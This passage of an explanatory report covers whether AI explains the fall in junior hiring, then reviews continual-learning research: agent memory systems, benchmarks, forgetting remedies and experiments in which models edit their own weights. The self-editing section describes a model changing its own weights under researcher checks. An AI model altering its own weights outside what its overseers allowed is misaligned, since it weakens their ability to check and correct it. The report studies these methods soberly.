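| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates | −9 |
| Interest rates, remote work and graduates together | −8, not statistically significant |

It is unclear whether estimates of AI's effect on jobs should control for education. If graduates' jobs have declined because models can do what graduates learned, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The smaller estimate, which controls for education, is better if the pandemic harmed students' education or something else hurt graduates' prospects.

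Lambert and Schindler (2026) pose the biggest challenge in *The Broken Ladder*. They think remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. The two effects are hard to separate because AI and remote work affect mostly the same office jobs. Across occupations, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77.

Their explanation depends on how people learn at work. A firm often loses money on a beginner at first, and hires one partly because she may become an experienced worker. In their model, the value of a junior employee to the firm is

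$$V_J = \frac{\psi F_s - w_J + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta_J}$$

where $\psi F_s$ is what the junior adds to output after subtracting the senior time spent on supervision, and $w_J$ is her wage. $V_S$ is the value of a senior employee, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, $r$ is the interest rate and $\delta_J$ is the rate at which juniors leave.

Suppose a junior adds $30,000 a year and earns $40,000, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, $r$ is 0.05 and $\delta_J$ is 0.15. If juniors take two years on average to become seniors, λ is 0.5 and hiring one is worth about $57,000. If working from home doubles that time to four years, λ falls to 0.25 and the value drops to about $33,000, even though the junior does as much work today. These numbers are invented to illustrate why slower learning could reduce hiring. AI could also reduce hiring by doing the junior's tasks more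 cheaply, which would lower the value of her current output.

Other researchers have found that distance does interfere with learning. Lambert and Schindler cite work by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that software engineers who sat near their coworkers received 18.3% more feedback on their code. The benefits were largest for young engineers and those new to the firm.

Lambert and Schindler compared the two explanations using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, higher exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new jobs that went to juniors. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank, often to nearly nothing.

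Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen could not reproduce this with the payroll data. When they followed the same method as closely as possible, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The two groups use different records and define juniors differently, one by age and the other by the position and the worker's history. The payroll study also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

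The size of AI's effect remains uncertain, however. Exposed jobs had been losing ground to others since their boom in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, although by late 2022 they had only returned to their pre-pandemic level, and the decline continued after that. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind by about 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but only about 2 in a national survey. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

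Whichever cause matters more, fewer beginners now learn on the job in these occupations. The customer-support assistant learned its best practices from skilled agents, who were once beginners. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money for a few years, but it will later have fewer experts to employ and fewer good examples for training its next model.

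## Whether notes and long context can replace lasting learning

A company that uses models in place of beginners still needs the models to learn how the company works. While a model's weights stay fixed, anything it learns about the company has to come through its context window. Notes and long contexts have made such models considerably better at some tasks, but the models still fail to use much of the information in their context.

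### Four ways to improve a frozen model

The simplest substitute for lasting learning is to put examples in the prompt, as our nurse could do with her corrected handover notes. But the examples take up space in every session.

A company can also keep its documents outside the model and use software to fetch the relevant ones, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A common search method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "sepsis" counts for more than "patient". The software copies the best matches into the context window. This supplies facts that were missing from the training data, but nothing accumulates, so the same search returns the same documents tomorrow regardless of what happened today.

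Notes that the model writes after each task do accumulate. In Reflexion, an early system of this kind, an agent criticised its failed attempt in words and then tried again.

Some systems store skills as programs. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, builds a library of working code that it can reuse instead of figuring out the steps again. This method only suits skills that a program can carry out.

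### From a failed task to a rule

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a memory system in enough detail to follow one correction through it. An agent serves customers of an imaginary bank, and another model plays the customers. The agent can search about 700 policy documents and change records in the bank's database.

Suppose a customer wants the card with the most cash back and no annual fee, and the agent applies for the wrong one. The correction then goes through these steps:

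1. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and reports a failure.
2. The program shows the agent the correct actions and how they differ from what it did.
3. The agent writes a rule of the form "WHEN a customer wants this, THEN apply for that card". It adds the question that a later agent would probably search for.
4. Software checks that the rule contains the decisive details, such as the exact name of the card, and rejects it if any are missing.
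5. The memory system, called Spark, filters out malicious or worthless entries, merges duplicates and stores the rule.
6. When a similar request comes in, a reminder in the prompt tells the agent to search its memory. If the search finds the rule, the agent must follow it or explain why it doesn't apply.

The agent can save lessons only after a conversation has ended, so it can't store a confident mistake before finding out the result. But a lesson can still fail to help if it describes the situation too narrowly for a later search to find it, or if the agent finds it and misapplies it.

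The results for task 12 fit this sequence. Mistral Large, an open model from the French company Mistral, failed all four attempts at the task without memory. With memory and corrections, it failed the first attempt and passed the next three.

### Four attempts at 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues ran the agent on 97 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent attempted every task once in each of four rounds, for a total of 388 conversations per condition. In the baseline condition, it could search the policy documents but had no memory of earlier attempts. In the "experience" condition, it also had the memory and was told after each attempt whether it had passed. The "instruction" condition was the same as the "experience" condition, except that the agent also received the correct actions after each failure.

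In published results, the best models solved about 25% of the tasks, and only about 40% when the essential documents were already in the prompt.

| Model and feedback | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 0.064 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, pass or fail | 0.103 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 0.170 | 32 | 0.65 |
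| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 0.248 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 0.397 | 62 | 0.83 |

Corrections multiplied the success rate by 2.6 for Mistral Large and by 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model. All the gains over the baselines were statistically significant, although the gain from pass-or-fail feedback was small (0.039, with an uncertainty range of 0.008 to 0.072).

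These averages include the first round, when the memory held nothing about the task. When the agent received corrections, Mistral Large went from completing 9 of the 97 tasks in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Mistral Large still failed 74 tasks in the fourth round, even though the agent had received the correct actions after every earlier failure.

The last column measures retention. It is the probability that an agent that passed a task passes it again in the next round:

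$$\text{hold rate} = P(\text{pass in round } t+1 \mid \text{pass in round } t)$$

An agent without any memory can also have a high hold rate, because the tasks it passes tend to be easy ones. If its chance of passing task $i$ is always $p_i$, its hold rate will be about

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

An agent that always passes the same ten tasks and fails the rest would score a perfect 1. Mistral Large scored 0.61 without memory, so its 0.65 with corrections is almost no evidence that it retained anything. The 0.88 is higher but comes from only 26 cases. Sonnet 5's improvement from 0.70 to 0.83 was statistically significant.

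The results for individual tasks are also mixed. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 tasks that it had never solved in the baseline. It solved three of them on the first attempt, before the memory contained any lesson from that task, so some of the 22 are probably luck. It solved 13 of the 22 only once, but six of those successes came in the last round, so it had no chance to repeat them.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that it repeats the same tasks. Late in the first round, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents did about as well on their first attempts as they did without memory. The lessons helped when a task was repeated but hardly at all on different tasks, which Tablan and colleagues think is because each task depends on its own rule. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can reuse some of what they stored, but it shows very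 little about whether a lesson from one problem helps with another.

The paper argues that the memory does more than store answers, because the agent has to recognise the situation in a new conversation and one model can use another's notes. Mistral Large scored 0.289 with the notes Sonnet 5 had accumulated, compared with 0.237 in the fourth round with its own. Sonnet 5 rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with Mistral Large's notes. These results support the idea that a company can hand its notes to the next model it adopts. They do little to show that the memory holds more than answers, because stored answers would help a second model too.

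All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, though they have released their data and test software. They ran each condition only once. The feedback was always correct, but real customers and supervisors are sometimes wrong.

### Learning from unfamiliar material

Many of the banking tasks depend on one rule, whereas a new employee may have to learn a whole manual. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tested whether models can learn that much from their context. Experts wrote 500 contexts with material that was very unlikely to be in the models' training data. Some contain the laws of an imaginary country or an invented programming language, and others contain the manual of an obscure product. The contexts include everything a model needs to complete the test's 1,899 tasks.

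Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten leading models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the ten averaged 17.2%. The contexts average only about 10,400 tokens, so the models didn't fail for lack of space.

Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a model met each criterion independently with probability $q$, it would solve a typical task with probability $q^{16.6}$, so a score of 23.7% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.92. GPT-5.1 may therefore have got most details right in most tasks. That would be useless for a medicine chart but might be fine for the first draft of a report.

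The criteria seem fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements to their origin and found 95.5% of them in the task or its context, mostly stated explicitly. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models with such tasks and found only limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt.

The models often overlooked or misused the material they were given. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62%, with some failures involving both. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but in its alternative plan it left out the airspace request the manual required and didn't specify which drone should fly where.

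Models did worse on longer inputs. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Developers have released several generations of models since. Tencent's newer Hy3 is first with 23.8% in AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench*, a ranking on a price-comparison site, but the ranking covers only three models and none of the current leaders. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The contexts are also tidier than the information people work with in most workplaces. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test, uses group conversations, personal archives and traces of people's behaviour, which are closer to what an employee learns from.

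### Learning over a series of tasks

A new employee also has to work some things out from one task to the next, because nobody has written them down. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Tencent's similarly named test, tests this with six series of 12 to 120 tasks each. Each series has a hidden pattern that, once found, makes later tasks easier.

In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a cryptically labelled database of Amazon product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the structure of the database changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

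Each system does the series once with its history and once with a fresh start before every task. If $\bar r_{\text{history}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average scores and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible one, the gain from experience is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{history}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 with fresh starts and 0.55 with its history, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 when it could have improved by 0.60. The gain measures learning separately from initial ability, since a strong model can score highly without learning anything. The table shows seven of the twelve systems.

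| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Keeps the whole history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
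| Keeps a notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Keeps a notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems, but this holds only for the notepads and for ACE, which cost the most and learned little. Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model, at the same cost. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, puts Mem0 slightly ahead, with a gain of 22.4% against 18.9% for the full history. The series are also fairly short, which favours keeping everything. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) accepts that they may have been too short to expose the limits of that approach.

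In some failures, the system still had the feedback but did not learn from it. In the sales series, an agent concluded that its forecast was too high and lowered it. When the next result suggested that the new forecast was too low, the agent returned to the original instead of trying a value in between. In a series of medical studies, an agent with a notepad dismissed relevant notes as coming "from a different study schema".

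The programming results are relevant to Amodei's claim that reading a company's code can replace months of experience with it. The agent fixed 19 problems in the same code and scored higher when it took fewer steps. Sonnet 4.6 did only slightly better with its full history than when it started fresh. Perhaps it reads code so quickly that remembering saves little effort, as Amodei would expect, or it may have failed to use what it had already found.

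Nobody can yet say whether a gain of 25% is low compared with a person's, because Snorkel AI is still working on human scores. The leaderboard also has no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and no system that updates its weights.

### One model with two harnesses

Newer models can do much better when the software around them manages the context well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

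In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two *harnesses*, the software that runs a model and controls what enters its context window. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a score of 62.7% on the standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison between companies' models. Astra scored 99.9% on a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model has saturated the test, based on the higher score.

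Both results are from the same day, so better training does not explain the 37-point gap. They are the best evidence so far for the view that frozen models will be enough. A model with fixed weights learned to play unfamiliar games almost perfectly, and the way software handled its context made a large difference. The low scores on the two older tests may therefore reflect the models and harnesses of that time more than any permanent limit.

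But games are a favourable case, because the player sees the result of each move at once and has to remember what it learns only until the game ends. A nurse may not see a patient get worse until hours after a mistake, and the nurse still has to remember the lesson next year.

### The cost of keeping everything

Keeping the whole history gets expensive as it grows. If each task adds $m$ tokens and the model reads the full history once per task, then after $n$ tasks it has read

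$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 20,000 tokens a task, the history fills a million-token window after 50 tasks, and the model has read 25.5 million tokens in total. With fresh starts it would have read 1 million. Providers can store the results of processing earlier text and charge less when a model uses it again, but the amount of text still grows in the same way.

Notes are far shorter than the conversations they come from, so they can cover many more tasks for the same money. A rule about a credit card might take 100 tokens instead of the 20,000 in the conversation that led to it. But those 100 tokens have to be chosen, and in these systems the model usually chooses them.

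### What summaries leave out

According to Tablan and colleagues, Zahn and Chana (2026) found that compressing a model's context lost 60% of the facts in it and silently dropped instructions about how the model should behave. Losing an instruction can be worse than losing a fact, because the model carries on as if nobody had given the instruction.

Losses also add up when software summarises a summary. If each round kept a random 90% of the details, only about 35% would be left after ten rounds. Suppose the nurse's model records that her ward puts allergies first, except on transfer forms. If the next summary drops the exception, the model will put allergies first on every transfer form, and nothing in the notes will show why that is wrong.

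One remedy is to keep the original record and let the model search it. OpenAI describes an experimental setting in Codex, its programming tool, that lets Astra find requirements and test results in earlier messages when its notes leave them out. This is sensible, but it works only if the model detects that something is missing, and a summary that omits the exception for transfer forms looks complete.

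*Prosaic Continual Learning* gives grounds for optimism about this problem. Agents already need good summaries to continue a long task when the context window fills up, so AI companies have a strong reason to train models to write them. A model that gets better at summarising for itself should also get better at writing notes for later sessions.

### Notes that conflict

More notes can make a system worse if they conflict. Two customers may ask for what sounds like the same card but need different ones, and a search of the notes will then return two rules. Spark lets the agent combine them into one rule with a branch for each case. The branches must depend on something the customer says or does, because an agent can't apply a rule based on something it will never observe.

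Notes can also become outdated. In the database series, Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep wrong early beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Spark's instructions could make this worse. Under them, the agent must not weaken a verified rule because of a later experience, and must record the conflict in a separate note. This protects a good rule from one misleading conversation, but it could also preserve a rule that the bank has since changed. The experiment didn't test whether Spark's routine clean-up would remove such rules in time, because the bank's policies never changed.

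A model can do worse with bad notes than with none. Sonnet 5 solved task 57 three times out of four without memory, and never with its own memory and corrections. With Mistral Large's notes, it solved the task every time. A result from one task could be chance, but we would expect this pattern from a misleading rule. Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a model given another model's notes did worse than with no memory.

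### Skills that are hard to write down

Notes work best when the lesson is a fact or a rule. In CL-bench, models did worst when they had to find the rule themselves, for example from experimental data, and solved only 11.8% of these tasks on average. Sonnet 4.6 also gained almost nothing from experience in a series of 120 poker tasks, although its opponent followed a fixed strategy with exploitable weaknesses.

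Neither result is really about tacit knowledge. Someone who spots the weakness in a poker opponent's strategy can write it down in a sentence. The hard part is spotting it, and better reasoning might solve that. By contrast, a saxophone teacher already knows what the pupil should do, but her description doesn't enable the pupil to do it.

Stored examples and programs can hold some things that words cannot. A robot could save the exact motor commands it used to pick up a cup and repeat them later. But if the cup has moved five centimetres, the robot will miss it. To adjust the movement, the robot needs a general skill, which in current robots is mostly in the weights.

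## Whether a deployed model's weights can keep learning

A developer can update a model's weights after release. A robot that misses the cup could practise until it could reach the cup in any position, and our nurse's model could train every night on her corrections. But new training can make a network worse at things it learned earlier, and a model that changes every night is harder to check than one that stays the same.

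### How a new task overwrites an old one

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many paragraphs a handover note should have:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The input $x_1$ is 1 for every note, and $x_2$ is 1 if the patient is moving to another ward and 0 otherwise. Transfer notes should have two paragraphs, and ordinary notes should have three. Both weights start at 0.

We first train the network on transfer notes. Both inputs are 1, so training raises both weights equally until they reach 1 and the prediction is 2. Then we train it on ordinary notes alone. Here $x_2$ is 0, so $w_2$ doesn't affect the error and stays at 1, while $w_1$ rises to 3.

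| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Transfer note (should be 2) | Ordinary note (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on transfer notes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on ordinary notes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Weights that would fit both | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network now predicts four paragraphs for a transfer note, although it had enough weights for both tasks. Training didn't reach the solution in the last row because the error on ordinary notes doesn't depend on how the network handles transfers. A language model has billions of weights, but its skills share many of them, so training on one skill can damage another in the same way.

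### Two kinds of memory in the brain

People also add new knowledge to a brain that already holds old knowledge. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids overwriting old knowledge by splitting learning between two regions. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records single experiences quickly and keeps them separate. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep the hippocampus replays recent experiences, so the neocortex can adjust to them gradually, mixed in with older material.

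The American patient Henry Molaison lost much of both hippocampi in a 1953 operation. He could still hold a conversation and kept many of his older memories, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. A frozen model is in a similar position when its session ends. But Molaison got better with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he could not remember practising. Some manual skills therefore seem to reach lasting memory by another route.

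### Four ways to protect old skills

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. If we alternate transfer notes and ordinary notes in the example, the weights move towards 3 and −1, and the network learns both tasks. But replay requires access to the old examples. A company that adapts another developer's model rarely has the model's pretraining data, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep the notes.

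Another approach is to penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the best-known version, *elastic weight consolidation*, in 2017. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the error on task B, $\theta_i$ is weight number $i$, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value after task A. $F_i$ estimates how strongly the network's predictions on task A depend on that weight, and λ sets how much old knowledge counts against new.

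In the handover example, both weights matter equally for transfer notes, so both have an $F$ of 1. If λ is 1 and the error is half the squared difference, training on ordinary notes ends at weights of 2 and 1. The network then predicts three paragraphs for a transfer note and two for an ordinary one, an error of one on each. It has forgotten less than before but also learned less. It can't reach 3 and −1 because the formula penalises a change in each weight separately, even when a fall in one would cancel a rise in the other.

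A developer can also leave the old weights alone and train a small added module. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a module of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites research in which models trained this way learned less than fully fine-tuned models but also forgot less. Removing the module restores the original model exactly. But training one module on a series of tasks can overwrite what it learned earlier, and a system with a separate module for each task needs a way to choose which one to use.

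*Self-distillation* uses the model as its own teacher. Suppose our nurse's corrected notes are in the context window, so the model drafts new ones properly. Software records the probabilities it gives each possible next token, then trains a copy that cannot see the corrected notes to produce the same probabilities. Training minimises

$$\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

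where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The sum is zero when teacher and student agree. They start as the same model, so they already agree about most things, and training changes little apart from the lesson. This turns what the model learned within a session into a lasting change.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that retains its old knowledge can still lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they learned no better than a shallow network. Some units had become stuck at zero and contributed nothing, and many weights had grown so large that an ordinary update hardly changed them.

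Their remedy, continual backpropagation, scores every unit by how active it is and how large its outgoing weights are. At intervals it replaces a tiny share of the lowest-scoring units with new ones. A new unit has random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not affect the network's output until training changes those weights. New units would start with the lowest scores, so the algorithm protects them from replacement for a while.

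This keeps a network able to learn, but it is not designed to preserve rare old skills, and a unit that matters only once a year could look useless. The experiments also used networks far smaller than a language model, so they don't show how soon a large model would have this problem.

### Google's sleep method

Google researchers have tried to build the brain's division between fast and slow learning into a model. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes a continuum memory system, a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, and an experimental model, Hope, that uses one. For example, a fast block that updated every thousand tokens could hold the details of the current job, while a slow block that updated every million tokens could keep what had proved useful over a longer period.

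Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, added a way to move information from fast blocks to slow ones. The paper came out in June, and Google publicised the method on 27 October. As Search Engine Journal describes it, the model goes through these steps:

1. While awake, the model takes in new material and holds it in its fast memory.
2. When it goes to sleep, it stops taking input and activates small modules that had been dormant.
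3. It trains these modules, which belong to slower-changing blocks, to reproduce what the fast memory contains. The researchers call this *knowledge seeding*.
4. It clears the temporary memory so that it can use the space again.
5. It then "dreams", generating practice material by combining modules from different subjects at random. A filter selects the useful samples, and the model trains on those.

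The method stores new material in separate weights, which avoids the problem in the handover example. It was tested on open Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. When a model used it to learn to translate one unfamiliar language after another, its scores on the earlier languages hardly fell, whereas models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning lost their ability in the earlier ones. Models also learned facts from documents better with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning.

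Search Engine Journal notes that the researchers do not report how much computing a night's sleep takes, that nobody outside the team has repeated the results, and that Google has announced no product, so this does not yet fulfil Douglas's prediction. Somebody also chose the documents that contained the facts. In a real conversation, the model would have to keep the nurse's remark about allergies and discard her remark about the weather. Note-taking systems have the same difficulty, but a bad choice is harder to correct in the weights than in notes.

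### Eight methods on the same tasks

The remedies are hard to compare because researchers usually test each one differently. In July 2026 Harrington and colleagues tested eight methods on the same series of tasks, starting each time from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two methods change only the prompt, and the others train weights or small added components.

| Method | What it changes | How it learns |
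|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt | Rewrites the prompt after reviewing mistakes and keeps the best version |
| ACE | A playbook in the prompt | Adds, keeps and drops entries |
| SFT | All weights | Trains on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as teacher |
| GRPO | All weights | Reinforces the better of several attempts |
| SDPO | All weights | Learns to prefer its high-scoring attempts to its low-scoring ones |
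| Cartridges | A small component for each stage | Compresses the training material into the component |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily | Adjusts them while reading an input, then resets them |

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ once the model has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. For a series of $n$ tasks, *backward transfer* is

$$\frac{(a_{n,1} - a_{1,1}) + (a_{n,2} - a_{2,2}) + \dots + (a_{n,n-1} - a_{n-1,n-1})}{n-1}$$

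It compares the final score on each earlier task with the score right after training on it, so a negative value means forgetting. *Forward transfer* is

$$\frac{(a_{1,2} - a_{0,2}) + (a_{2,3} - a_{0,3}) + \dots + (a_{n-1,n} - a_{0,n})}{n-1}$$

where $a_{0,2}$, for example, is the untrained model's score on the second task. It measures whether earlier training helped with a task the model had not yet practised.

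Suppose a model learns three tasks in order. It scores 60% on the first and 70% on the second right after training on each, but after training on all three, it scores 50% and 40%. Its backward transfer is the average of −10 and −30, or −20 points. Suppose also that training on the first task raised its score on the second from 30% to 35%, and training on the first two lowered its score on the third from 40% to 39%. Its forward transfer is the average of +5 and −1, or +2 points.

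In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. GEPA changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone, so a company could undo this forgetting by restoring the old prompt. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. With Cartridges and In-place TTT, the model forgot less than with the prompt methods but learned little.

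Some of the forgetting may be superficial, because each task required a different answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model could lose its whole finance score by forgetting to put a box around its answers. The tool test had only 50 questions, so a score near 57% has a standard error of about 7 points, and small differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

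The second experiment tested whether a model could replace outdated facts. Harrington and colleagues compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained the model on 500 changed facts from each interval. They tested it on changed facts and on 50 unchanged ones. SDFT, the most successful method in the first experiment, did badly here. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 over the three intervals. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO improved on changed facts without such a drop on unchanged ones.

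The paper's appendix undermines much of this result. Many of the supposed changes were only new formatting or reordered lists, so the researchers filtered them out. They also gave partial credit for partly correct answers. On this cleaned test, SDFT and SDPO did no serious damage to the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but most methods hardly learned the changed ones. SDPO and GRPO did best, each reaching about 0.22 on the last interval, where SDPO had started at 0.17. The cleaned test therefore weakens the evidence that updating some facts damages knowledge of others, but it also casts more doubt on whether the updates work.

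In a third experiment, the model learned to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT eventually reached about 62% accuracy on reports from later years, while GRPO got worse because poorly reasoned predictions often turned out to be right and were rewarded. There were 50 test reports a year, so the 62% could be partly due to luck.

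The last experiment is closest to a job. An agent carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-weight model went from 0 to 40% after fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, but completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. This fine-tuning is like learning from a demonstration rather than from one's own mistakes.

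No method did well at everything, so a company would have to know whether it wants to add a skill, replace a fact or follow a slow trend before choosing one. The results also come from one fairly small model that answered without extended reasoning, and larger models may behave differently.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these methods, people choose the training procedure. A newer idea is to let a model inspect weights and change them directly, as a programmer edits code. In a November 2026 blog post, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues described how GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

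In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights. They gave the model its 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a programming workspace that blocked ordinary training. The model could run itself 20 times to compare edited and unedited versions. Before it submitted an edit, software tested the edit on practice problems hidden from the model. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

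The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. It raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems the model had never seen, with eight answers to each. Before the edit, the model often lost points because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit made this failure less common, but nothing suggests that the model learned any new mathematics.

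| Session | Decision | Change in the practice check (points) | Change on the 490 problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | +2.5 | +0.5, not significant |
| 2 | Submitted | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Found no edit worth keeping | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew after the check | +0.2 each | Not tested |
| 8 | Submitted | +2.5 | +6.6 |

Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the original weights, so later sessions did not build on earlier ones. They write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions, but this is because each submitted edit replaced the one before and the later ones happened to be better. Nobody could have predicted this from the practice check, which favoured session 2's edit over session 8's and gave the best edit the same score as one that achieved almost nothing. The check limited answers to 4,096 tokens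 and the final test allowed 16,384, which may explain part of the mismatch.

The model also repaired a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote part of one layer with noise. Out of 200 problems, the damaged copy solved none, the repaired copy solved 33%, and the original solved 58.5%. Smaller models in the same family, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, changed their own weights at random and broke themselves. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger.

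Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, give reasons to be careful with that conclusion. They let a model with only 0.8 billion weights propose edits to its own weights, and a program kept the edits that improved the model's practice scores. The model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 11.8% to 61.0%. Unlike Fan and colleagues, they let the model continue from its edited weights, and in lucky runs it improved further.

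The small model showed little sign of understanding what it was doing. When the program listed the model's layers in order, 62% of its valid edits went to the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the order was random. Its whole explanation for one edit that the program kept was "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence copied from an answer to a practice question. In one version of the experiment, random edits did as well on school mathematics as the model's own (32.8% against 31.9%), though worse on a harder test. The 61.0% result was the best of 24 runs, and runs that the researchers had picked in advance gained about 25 points on average.

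Much of the small model's improvement therefore came from trying many edits and keeping those that happened to work. The 27-billion-weight model worked more carefully, measuring its internal states before some edits and dropping edits that failed. But its best edit was a single uniform change, which a long search might also find. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by the newspaper's automated newsroom, reports no independent replication by 26 November.

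### Products that learn from their users

Some companies already retrain a product on what its users do. Cursor explained in September 2025 that it releases new versions of its code-completion model several times a day and trains each on how programmers responded to the last. In the company's example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and making no suggestion earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

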